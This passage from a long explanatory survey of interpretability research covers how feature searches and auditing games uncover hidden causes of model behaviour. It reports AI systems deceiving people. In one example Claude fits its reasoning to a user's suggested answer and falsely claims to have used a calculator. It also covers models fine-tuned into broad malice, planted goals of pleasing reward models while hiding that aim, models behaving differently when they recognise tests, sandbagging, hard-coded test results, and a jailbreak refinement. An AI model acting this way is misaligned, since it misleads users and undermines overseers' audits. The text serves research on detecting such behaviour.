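The graph for the 0.8 shows that Claude had worked backwards. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", and from there to features for writing an 8. In effect, Claude solved

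$$5x = 4, \qquad x = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

and presented $x$ as the cosine.

The evidence that Claude worked backwards comes from experiments, since an honest calculation would also give 0.8 to one decimal place (the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755). When the team suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, Claude consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude correctly took the square root of 64 to be 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

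The team also asked Claude for the cosine without suggesting an answer. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This is weaker evidence because the graph captures only part of what the model does. Claude might, for instance, favor certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

A researcher can change the user's suggested answer without looking inside the model, and earlier studies had exposed misleading explanations this way. The graph also shows the division by 5, though a researcher could infer that from outputs such as 0.8 for a suggested answer of 4 and 0.6 for a suggested answer of 3. The graph doesn't show why Claude uses the suggestion, which again depends on attention.

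This finding is graded "expected" because Lindsey and colleagues say they analysed these prompts "with a clear guess for what the result might be". They add that the experiments therefore do not simulate a harder audit in which researchers have no strong expectations. Their statement is more reliable than most recollections of surprise because it makes the result look less impressive.

### Surprise in the details

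In response to people who find such results unsurprising, Lindsey and colleagues argue that even when researchers can guess the broad mechanism, they still have to guess the details before they can test a complete hypothesis. Their argument excludes details that a computer could find by trying every option, such as the layer or token where a step takes place. They also admit that they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison.

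The argument is reasonable, but it could make every search count as a discovery, since any sufficiently detailed account contains something nobody predicted. A stricter rule would count a detail only if it led to an experiment that researchers would otherwise have been unlikely to run. In the team's study of a jailbreak, for example, they had expected Claude to keep going once it had begun a harmful answer, but had not anticipated that features for the start of a new sentence would help it stop. That finding led them to add an instruction not to use punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

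The 6-plus-9 feature easily meets the stricter rule, because hardly anyone studying arithmetic would have thought to test it on the year of a *Polymer* citation. The general "known answer" features probably also meet it, since the team used them to turn Claude's mistake about Karpathy into a refusal. The division by 5 probably does not, because anyone who suspected that Claude was fitting its reasoning to the user's answer would have tried changing that answer first.

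## Comparing features before and after training: why narrow fine-tuning made models broadly misaligned

The searches so far each examined one finished model. Researchers can also run the same SAE on a model before and after further training to see which features became more active. OpenAI used this method, which it called "model diffing", in 2025 to study a puzzling result that Betley and colleagues had reported that February. Betley's team had fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team named emergent misalignment.

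In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the effect did not depend on code. They generated bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original model suggests freelance work first, whereas the model trained on bad car advice starts with robbing a bank.

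The team asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had another language model grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o scored 0, the insecure-code model scored 20, and models trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56 and 71.

### Explanations before the search

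Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, gave a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) two months before OpenAI's paper. He suggested that the training gives a model an incentive to be malicious in one area and nothing pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere. This accounts for the lack of resistance, but it doesn't explain what spreads from code to bank robbery.

Joshi and colleagues had already proposed, in a 2024 paper that Wang and colleagues cite, that a language model learns many personas from its training text and picks one to suit the context. A model might therefore say something false, even if it has learned the correct answer, because the speaker it is imitating would say it. Joshi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on some facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones. Emergent misalignment looks like the same effect, except that harmful behavior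 generalizes instead of truthfulness.

Personas also appeared in plain text, in the reasoning that o3-mini writes out before it answers. After Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak character). Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such characters on far more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

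The team's own stated hypotheses were more general. It expected that the important representations had formed in pre-training, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, and that changes in the model's activations would reveal which concepts mattered. The team did not name specific concepts.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The SAE had 2.1 million features, and the team trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which had been through pre-training only. They then applied it to the chat version before and after fine-tuning. The score for feature $i$ is

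$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation over the tokens of the test conversations. The team averaged this score over nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and eight for obviously bad advice, and numbered the features by rank. Feature #1 is the one whose activation rose most.

A rise in activation may have nothing to do with misalignment. If bad-advice models happened to write more lists, for instance, a feature for lists would rise too. The team therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, it then looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and compared the misalignment scores at those strengths. These are the ten strongest:

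| Feature | Rank by rise on test questions | Rank by rise on training data | Score when steered up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 | 9 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 | 8 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 | 7 |
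| Scathing review | 269 | 316 | 6 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 | 6 |

None of the nine features that rose most is on the list, so the list depended heavily on the steering step. That step relied on a measure of misalignment, which the team had only because Betley and colleagues had already discovered the behaviour.

To check how much the first step depended on that knowledge, the team produced the ranks on training data by repeating the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning set in place of the test questions. The four strongest features were still among the top 75 of 2.1 million. Someone who had never seen the model give a misaligned answer could therefore have found the toxic persona feature after reading a few dozen descriptions, though they would have had no misalignment score for judging whether it mattered more than the features ranked near it.

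### A villain and several satirists

Several kinds of evidence support the name "toxic persona". In web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as German airmen laughing about buildings they had shelled. In chatbot conversations, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. It also distinguishes jailbreaks that assign the model a new character from other jailbreaks, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the feature represents a kind of character rather than harmful requests in general.

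Steering GPT-4o upwards with this feature raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, and its answers sounded like a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models downwards reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. Even setting aside the general limits of steering as evidence, something else must have contributed to the legal model's behaviour.

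A wider set of tests showed the same gap between steered and fine-tuned models. GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona feature recommended illegal acts in 54% of cases but made no more factual errors than it did without steering. The models trained on bad advice recommended illegal acts in 83 to 96% of cases and got facts wrong in 61 to 92%. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behavior.

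Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice about cars would activate a feature associated with villains. They steered the original GPT-4o with the feature and measured how well the model then predicted each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can therefore reduce its loss by making the feature more active. If the feature represents a character, making it more active would also bring out the character's other traits, including its views on how to make money quickly.

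This experiment is better evidence for the persona account than the steering alone because it connects the feature to the training that caused the problem. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad. Misalignment appeared in the test answers only once the share of bad training answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people, including some harmless ones, made it slightly incoherent and sometimes misaligned, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. The team thinks this is a different effect. When the team repeated the search on a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, it found other features. One, for descriptions of crimes, increased attempts to remove safety checks more than any other feature did.

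The toxic persona is graded "no guess stated" because the team had not named it as the cause before searching. The case is close to "expected", though, because Joshi and colleagues had published the general idea and a "bad boy persona" appeared in o3-mini's reasoning. If the team read that reasoning before labelling feature #10, the search mainly confirmed a suspicion.

The sarcasm features were probably more of a surprise. The earlier explanations concern malice, incentives and truthfulness, and none of them involves satire, but three of the four strongest features are active on text in which someone gives terrible advice as a joke or mocks another person. The variety of features also led the team to measure different kinds of misbehaviour separately, which showed that models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. Because that variety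 prompted an experiment, it counts as a discovery under the stricter rule suggested for the addition findings.

### Cheaper ways to find a direction

At about the same time, Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a way to control the behaviour without an SAE. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. Maar and colleagues later took the same kind of difference to study rhymes.

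Adding this direction to the original chat model made it misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model realigned it. A direction taken from one fine-tuned version of Qwen-14B also reduced misalignment in versions trained on other data. The method only requires computing two averages, whereas OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens. The result is consistent with the sceptics' case for simple methods, though two of those sceptics, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked on the study.

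The direction is harder to interpret than to use because it captures whatever differs between the two sets of answers, which might include their style. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a similar direction from 50 pairs of responses and, for this reason, does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment. There may also be more than one such direction. When Soligo and colleagues induced misalignment with the smallest possible change to the model's weights, training produced a direction almost at right angles to the average-difference one (cosine similarity 0.04, about 88°), though the two had similar effects later in the model.

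Anthropic's *Persona vectors* starts with a named trait and its definition, and an automated procedure finds the matching direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the calculation as another difference between two averages. Anthropic mainly studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

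Most people would first try the trait "evil" on a model that recommends robbing a bank, so the persona vector method would probably have found something like the toxic persona. The method also has practical uses. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* reports that persona vectors work across different datasets that cause misalignment, and another team cut emergent misalignment tenfold by ablating the relevant directions during fine-tuning. But researchers would have to think of sarcastic advice before they could get a vector for it. The closest trait on Anthropic's list is humor, and someone looking for the cause of malicious answers would have had little reason to choose it.

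The SAE therefore helped mainly by dividing a general tendency towards bad behaviour into parts, each with passages of text that suggest what it represents. Wang and colleagues write that it "immediately yielded a set of hypotheses" and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods, though this is their impression and they did not run a timed comparison. They also call the case relatively straightforward, because they already knew the behaviour, could grade it automatically and were looking for a large change after brief training.

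*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a similar search from May 2025, which a second group had begun independently. The group trained SAEs on Llama and Qwen models and found features that became more active with emergent misalignment, but stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. The choice of method is less likely to have been luck, since two groups made it within weeks of each other. However, the second group published its interpretations after reading OpenAI's, so the two sets of labels are not independent.

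### The features that became less active

OpenAI's original search ranked features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, so it left out any cause that consisted of a feature's activation falling. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, by Tom Dupré la Tour, reported results from the other end of the same ranking. Dupré la Tour took the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most and steered the misaligned models by increasing each one separately.

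The feature whose activation had fallen most after fine-tuning was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Increasing it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The feature is active on instructions and explanations in web text, and in chats it is most active on the token that opens an assistant's reply. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature. Several of the other effective features are active on advice or on answers to questions.

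Reducing many of these features in the original GPT-4o produced only limited misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature could both cause and suppress it. OpenAI interprets the villain features as driving the misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. The result fits the 2025 account but shows that it was less complete than it had seemed. The team could have found this months earlier by sorting the same list in reverse order.

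### Other models and a rival account

The same method gives similar results in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Sarcasm is the most telling of these, because it was the part of OpenAI's result that nobody seemed to expect.

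Most of the 400 features had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers knew they were looking for misalignment when they used their classification to choose about 30 candidates per model for steering. A team without that suspicion would have faced a long list of mostly formatting features.

If researchers find a persona feature by examining a model that is already misaligned, the feature may only describe the result of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this weakness in the original argument by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then testing their role in emergent misalignment against random directions. It also tried to separate persona from style, which earlier work had found entangled. The study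 supports OpenAI's view that fine-tuning draws on something the model learned earlier. However, the researchers began with personas, so the study tests the persona idea rather than discovering it again.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2026, disputes the account, arguing that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply make the model adopt a worse character but damages its ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. The evidence comes from questionnaires, on which models trained on insecure code gave answers that clustered near the top of the scale. These answers were quite different from those of ordinary models told to play a toxic character. If the fine-tuned models had only adopted such a character, the two sets of answers should have been more alike.

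This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but it is based on behaviour and does not show which features are active. A shift towards a bad persona and persona-model collapse could also happen together. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character it plays. If the assistant still became harmful, the shift would be possible without the collapse.

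In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ask why training doesn't just teach the model to give bad advice about cars, which the persona account leaves unexplained. They argue that general misalignment is the easier solution to reach. This fits the persona account, since strengthening a character the model has already learned may take less change than learning a new exception for one subject.

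### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the features for tests

Anthropic used the same kind of comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's safety tests, includes an "internals based diffing" investigation of how the model's representations changed during training. Ordinary post-training covers many tasks and has no single known side effect to explain, so this investigation was closer to the harder audit that Wang and colleagues said they had not attempted.

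*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, which suggests that the model was recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these features were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed the features, Claude remarked much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influences some of the model's behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized".

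The size of that influence is disputed. Transformer notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models even when the features were suppressed. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator Zvi argues that test recognition is not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use. He still thinks test recognition had some effect in many of the tests.

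The cause was already visible in what the model wrote. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic's report on a sister model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes many clear examples of both models saying they were in a test. Researchers who read those transcripts had the hypothesis without any feature search, and the suppression experiment used such remarks as one of its measures, so the finding is graded "expected". The features were still useful because they let Anthropic directly reduce the model's recognition that it was being tested, and look for that recognition when the model didn't mention it.

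Results from 2026 provide stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that this recognition is important. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on its behaviour have been modest. Another Anthropic system card lists "unsupervised model diffing" next to "targeted feature monitoring", which suggests that the company now runs open searches alongside checks for particular features. Later reports of features for recognising tests may come from following up a known cause, and counting them as new discoveries would make such discoveries look more common than they are.

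## Searches for planted causes by people who were not told them

In most of the cases so far, the people who read the features already knew the cause, suspected it, or had to recall afterwards what they had expected. A blind audit removes this problem. One group trains a model to behave in a certain way for a reason the group chose, and a second group uses the model and some tools to work out the reason. The searchers can't read a known answer into the features, and the organisers can mark their answers right or wrong. The organisers can also hand out different tools to see which help people discover a cause, which the detection and steering tests did not measure.

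In March 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind, which it calls an auditing game. Samuel Marks, first author of the profession-classifier study, helped lead it.

### A chatbot that pleases its grader

A chatbot can score well in training by catering to biases in the reward model that scores its answers, instead of by being helpful. Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude this aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team invented 52 biases and taught the model that reward models have them. One was that reward models favor chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belongs there. Another was that they favor camelCase variable names, even in Python, where snake_case is the standard.

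Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases as findings of a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it on sample answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behaviour and teach the model to hide its aim.

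The team left five biases out of this second stage, so only the documents covered them. One was a bias toward following a poem with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. But the model also came to exploit such biases more often, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a separate habit for each bias. That general aim would give the game a single right answer.

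### Four teams with unequal access

None of the four teams knew the model's planted aim beforehand. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts. VentureBeat doesn't report how long each team took, though Marks spoke of people spending "a few days" on such audits.

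The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, which included documents that described the biases in plain English. A team that found a few of those documents hardly needed features, so the teams' success is not clear evidence that looking inside the model helped. Testing a fifth team with the weights but no data would have shown how much the weights helped on their own.

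Having the model write the user's next message also worked. The model had learned to keep its aim secret only when it wrote as the assistant. Marks told VentureBeat that in the user's role it would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri and colleagues cite a rate of 1.2% of samples, or 11.4% when the model continued a third-person text about the assistant. At a rate of 1.2%, an auditor who draws 200 samples has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one that reveals something about its aim.

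Researchers also used SAEs to find features that were active when the model was pursuing its aim, even in answers to innocuous questions. VentureBeat doesn't report how much features, training data and questioning each contributed to the three wins, so they can't all be credited to feature search.

### Did the feature route need a lucky query?

VentureBeat doesn't describe the auditors' searches of the features, so its account can't show whether someone found the right one by chance. Later work on the model provides indirect evidence for and against that possibility.

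Following the original audit, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the features on the assistant token, which opens each of the chatbot's replies. Choosing this token required no inside knowledge, because someone auditing any chatbot might start there, whatever they suspected.

The auditors had not been told about the biases, but Anthropic had trained the SAE on data that included the planted documents. That made it more likely to have a feature for the biases than an SAE trained on ordinary text. A company auditing its own model could train an SAE this way, but an outside auditor usually could not.

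The replication used an SAE without this advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same documents and then trained it to conceal its aim. Having the model write as the user, or about the assistant in the third person, now revealed almost nothing. The researchers ranked the features of a standard SAE by their total activation on the assistant token and read the top 20. One of these features was active wherever the model catered to a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film.

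In the original Llama model, however, this feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who had not been told the planted cause might have labeled it "scientific writing" and not investigated further. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they write that they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

The best evidence about how much luck matters in the auditing game comes from AI agents. People can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the game to agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. All the agents started from the same position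 with the same tools, so a lot must have depended on which lead an agent happened to follow. Single agents also tended to fixate on their early ideas.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. The win rates may overstate the agents' performance, because the team also used this game while developing them.

### The same model, with the goal known

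The Anthropic team that traced the carrot couplet also studied the planted-goal model, but it knew the goal from the start. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on pre-training text, which included the planted documents but no chats. One feature represented the biases, and in that text it was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or the biases that study described.

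The team then presented 100 short questions and statements, each once as plain text and once in the format of a chat with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 chats and in one plain version, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other seemingly related features were active in 19 to 100% of the chats and in at most 3% of the plain versions. If the auditors' SAE had a similar feature, it would have been active in almost any chat they examined, but they would still have had to notice it among the other active features.

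The team also inhibited the bias features. When the model was about to add a rhyme about its own poem, this reduced the probability of doing so from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, it reduced the share of continuations that told the user to call 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share that told the user to vote from 56% to 0%. But most of the influence towards "chocolate" bypassed the bias features, so the model seems to have also learned the chocolate habit separately, perhaps because the team had trained it directly.

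The attribution-graph team explained the mechanism in much more detail than the blind teams needed to, but it started with the answer they had to find. The goal is therefore graded "expected" for that team. The team was surprised that the bias features were active in every chat, but it had stated no guess, so this detail is graded "no guess stated". The blind teams' finding gets the same grade, which deserves more confidence than usual because the organisers had withheld the answer from them.

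### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

One planted goal and four teams are too few to show much about the value of any single tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test results. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used either a milder or a stricter method to train each model not to confess. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

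The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of a run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them captured the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
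| Batches of chats in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2 |
| Batches of replies whose opening words are fixed | 51.6 |
| None (chat only) | 35.5 |
| Conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The first three are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. In each, a helper model writes and runs a varied batch of inputs. When the auditor had to write its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

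SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, used a language model to discard tokens whose features had no common theme, and listed the strongest features at each remaining token. The prompts did not target any particular behaviour, so the tool could help only if the behaviour affected the features active in ordinary conversation.

SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. These counts alone are not conclusive, because if the nine successes had fallen at random among the 32 runs, a split at least this favourable to SAEs would occur about once in 130 comparisons, and the team had 56 models to choose its example from.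 But the features were so relevant that the help was probably real. Other tools helped more. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

The search on the programming model failed even though the SAE returned the right kind of feature, one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model hard-coded its answers. Advocates value SAEs above all for suggesting hypotheses, but this auditor did not get from the feature to the right hypothesis, though a more capable one might have.

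### Secret words and hidden instructions

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower test in which models kept a specific secret. One model hinted at a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an instruction hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. A third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The auditor, a small language model, was told what kind of secret to look for, so it had less to discover than the teams in the auditing game.

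An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had shown why features might help. When a model's secret word was "smile", an SAE feature for "smile" activated strongly on several tokens of the model's hints, although the hints never included the word.

Hundreds of features may be active in one answer, so Cywiński and colleagues had to decide which to show the auditor. They scored each feature $f$ by

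$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of a large body of text on which it is active. In an invented example, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 10% of text scores about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). A feature with an average activation of only 1 that is active on 0.01% of text scores about 9.2 and ranks higher.

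This suits a rare word, but it could hide an always-present cause from an auditor, depending on the text used to compute $d_f$. If someone used the planted-goal model's own chats, a bias feature active in all of them would have $d_f$ near 1 and a score near zero. If they used general text instead, the same feature would rank high.

When the auditors questioned the models directly, black-box techniques again worked best. The auditors uncovered the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time by supplying the first words of the reply, such as "My secret is:", or by having the model write the user's turn. No technique worked well for the secret word. SAEs generally helped compared with having only the question and the answer, but by less than the black-box techniques did.

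Cywiński and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of reading activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next token, and the other method finds the tokens whose representations are most similar to the activations. The resulting lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of SAE features did. This is partly due to the task, since a single token can reveal a secret word or a gender, while a feature's description is usually broader.

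### Finding out whether anything is there

In all these tests, the auditors knew that the model was hiding something, which they may not know in a real audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game, organised largely by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared five models and made some of them underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. SAE features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the underperforming models. But a post about the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describes the SAE work as fairly quick and says it may have left too much room for personal interpretation. An auditor who is already looking for sandbagging can easily read a hedging feature as a sign of it.

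In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

### Are planted causes a fair test?

Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activity, and the training data may include documents devoted to the cause. In an earlier draft of the secrets study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models on little besides the secret, and the tools that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The team later added ten times as much unrelated chat data to prevent this.

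Planted causes may also be harder to find than natural ones. The organisers train the model not to confess, whereas many natural causes are visible to anyone who reads the output, as were Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested. The scoring can also be too strict. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks from the *AuditBench* models, so an auditor that discovered one of these got no credit.

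The usual defence of planted causes is that only they come with a known answer, and that organisers can vary how they plant them. *AuditBench* found that the planting method made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stricter kind. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

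This objection applies less to a comparison between tools than to a raw success rate. Narrow fine-tuning should favour tools that read activations, and training against confession should hinder tools that rely on questioning. Both distortions favour SAEs, which makes their poor results harder to dismiss. Another distortion favours the black-box tools, because having a model continue raw text suits models trained on documents, and these tools made most of their gains on those models.

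Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied model behaviour without planting any causes. They ran models on ordinary prompts, mostly real user conversations, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers above "max". When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers. Kantamneni, who led the 113-task comparison, and Marks are co-authors.

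The team then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to SAE features did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that describe activations in words. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, so a weak auditor is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

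These behaviours are mostly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues note that activation tools may be better suited to more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. A bigger limitation for discovery is that every question already contained a candidate cause, so the predictor had to judge whether the parameter names mattered but didn't have to think of them. An SAE could fail to help with that judgement and still lead researchers to a cause nobody had considered.

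The agent that did propose the parameter names worked only from prompts and answers. It has produced thousands of such explanations, at about $1 to $2 each with a leading model. In another case, Karvonen and colleagues asked why a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The team picked this example by hand, but also published 20 investigations chosen at random. They warn that many explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Even so, the agent is a cheap alternative to feature search for finding causes nobody has listed. Giving it SAE features while it is still looking for possible causes would test whether they help it find ones it otherwise misses.

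## Whether the features found are causes

Researchers can check the findings of a blind audit against a known cause, but nobody knows in advance what caused a behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training, so researchers need other evidence that the feature they found is a cause. They use four kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest. A "dictionary" is the full set of features that one SAE or transcoder has learned.

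| Evidence | Error it rules out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible label | The feature responds to nothing a person can recognise | The model may not use the feature |
| An effect when researchers change the feature | The feature only accompanies the real cause | The label may be wrong, or many other changes might have had the same effect |
| A correct prediction on new inputs | The label fits only the examples that suggested it | The feature may exist only in this dictionary |
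| Recovery by a different method or team | The finding depends on one dictionary or one team's choices | Both methods may have the same blind spot |

Researchers can test a label by giving it to a language model and asking which passages will activate the feature. Accurate predictions show that the label describes when the feature is active, but they don't show how the model being studied uses the feature.

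Tests of predictions on new inputs are harder to pass. The "living room" feature failed such a test when it stayed inactive on the French phrase. Other predictions are only partly correct. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The 98 would have looked like strong support on its own, but the team warns against reading much into it.

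The ranking is rough. If a second team only finds a feature with the same label, that adds less evidence than a well-chosen prediction does. A replication may also support a narrower claim than the original. For example, the open models planned a rhyme sound but showed little sign of planning a particular word.

### The graph describes a stand-in

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues measured how much that model differs from the original. When they replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer research model with learned features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test passages. They had excluded easy passages, on which the original model was at least 80% confident.

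For any single prompt, the team closes this gap by adding back whatever the features fail to reproduce. If $\mathbf{y}$ is an MLP's real output and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the features' version of it, the graph uses

$$\mathbf{y} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{e}$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a fixed correction for that prompt. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this agreement is built in and is no evidence that the two work the same way. If a researcher changes a feature, the real model's leftover part may change too, while $\mathbf{e}$ stays where it was.

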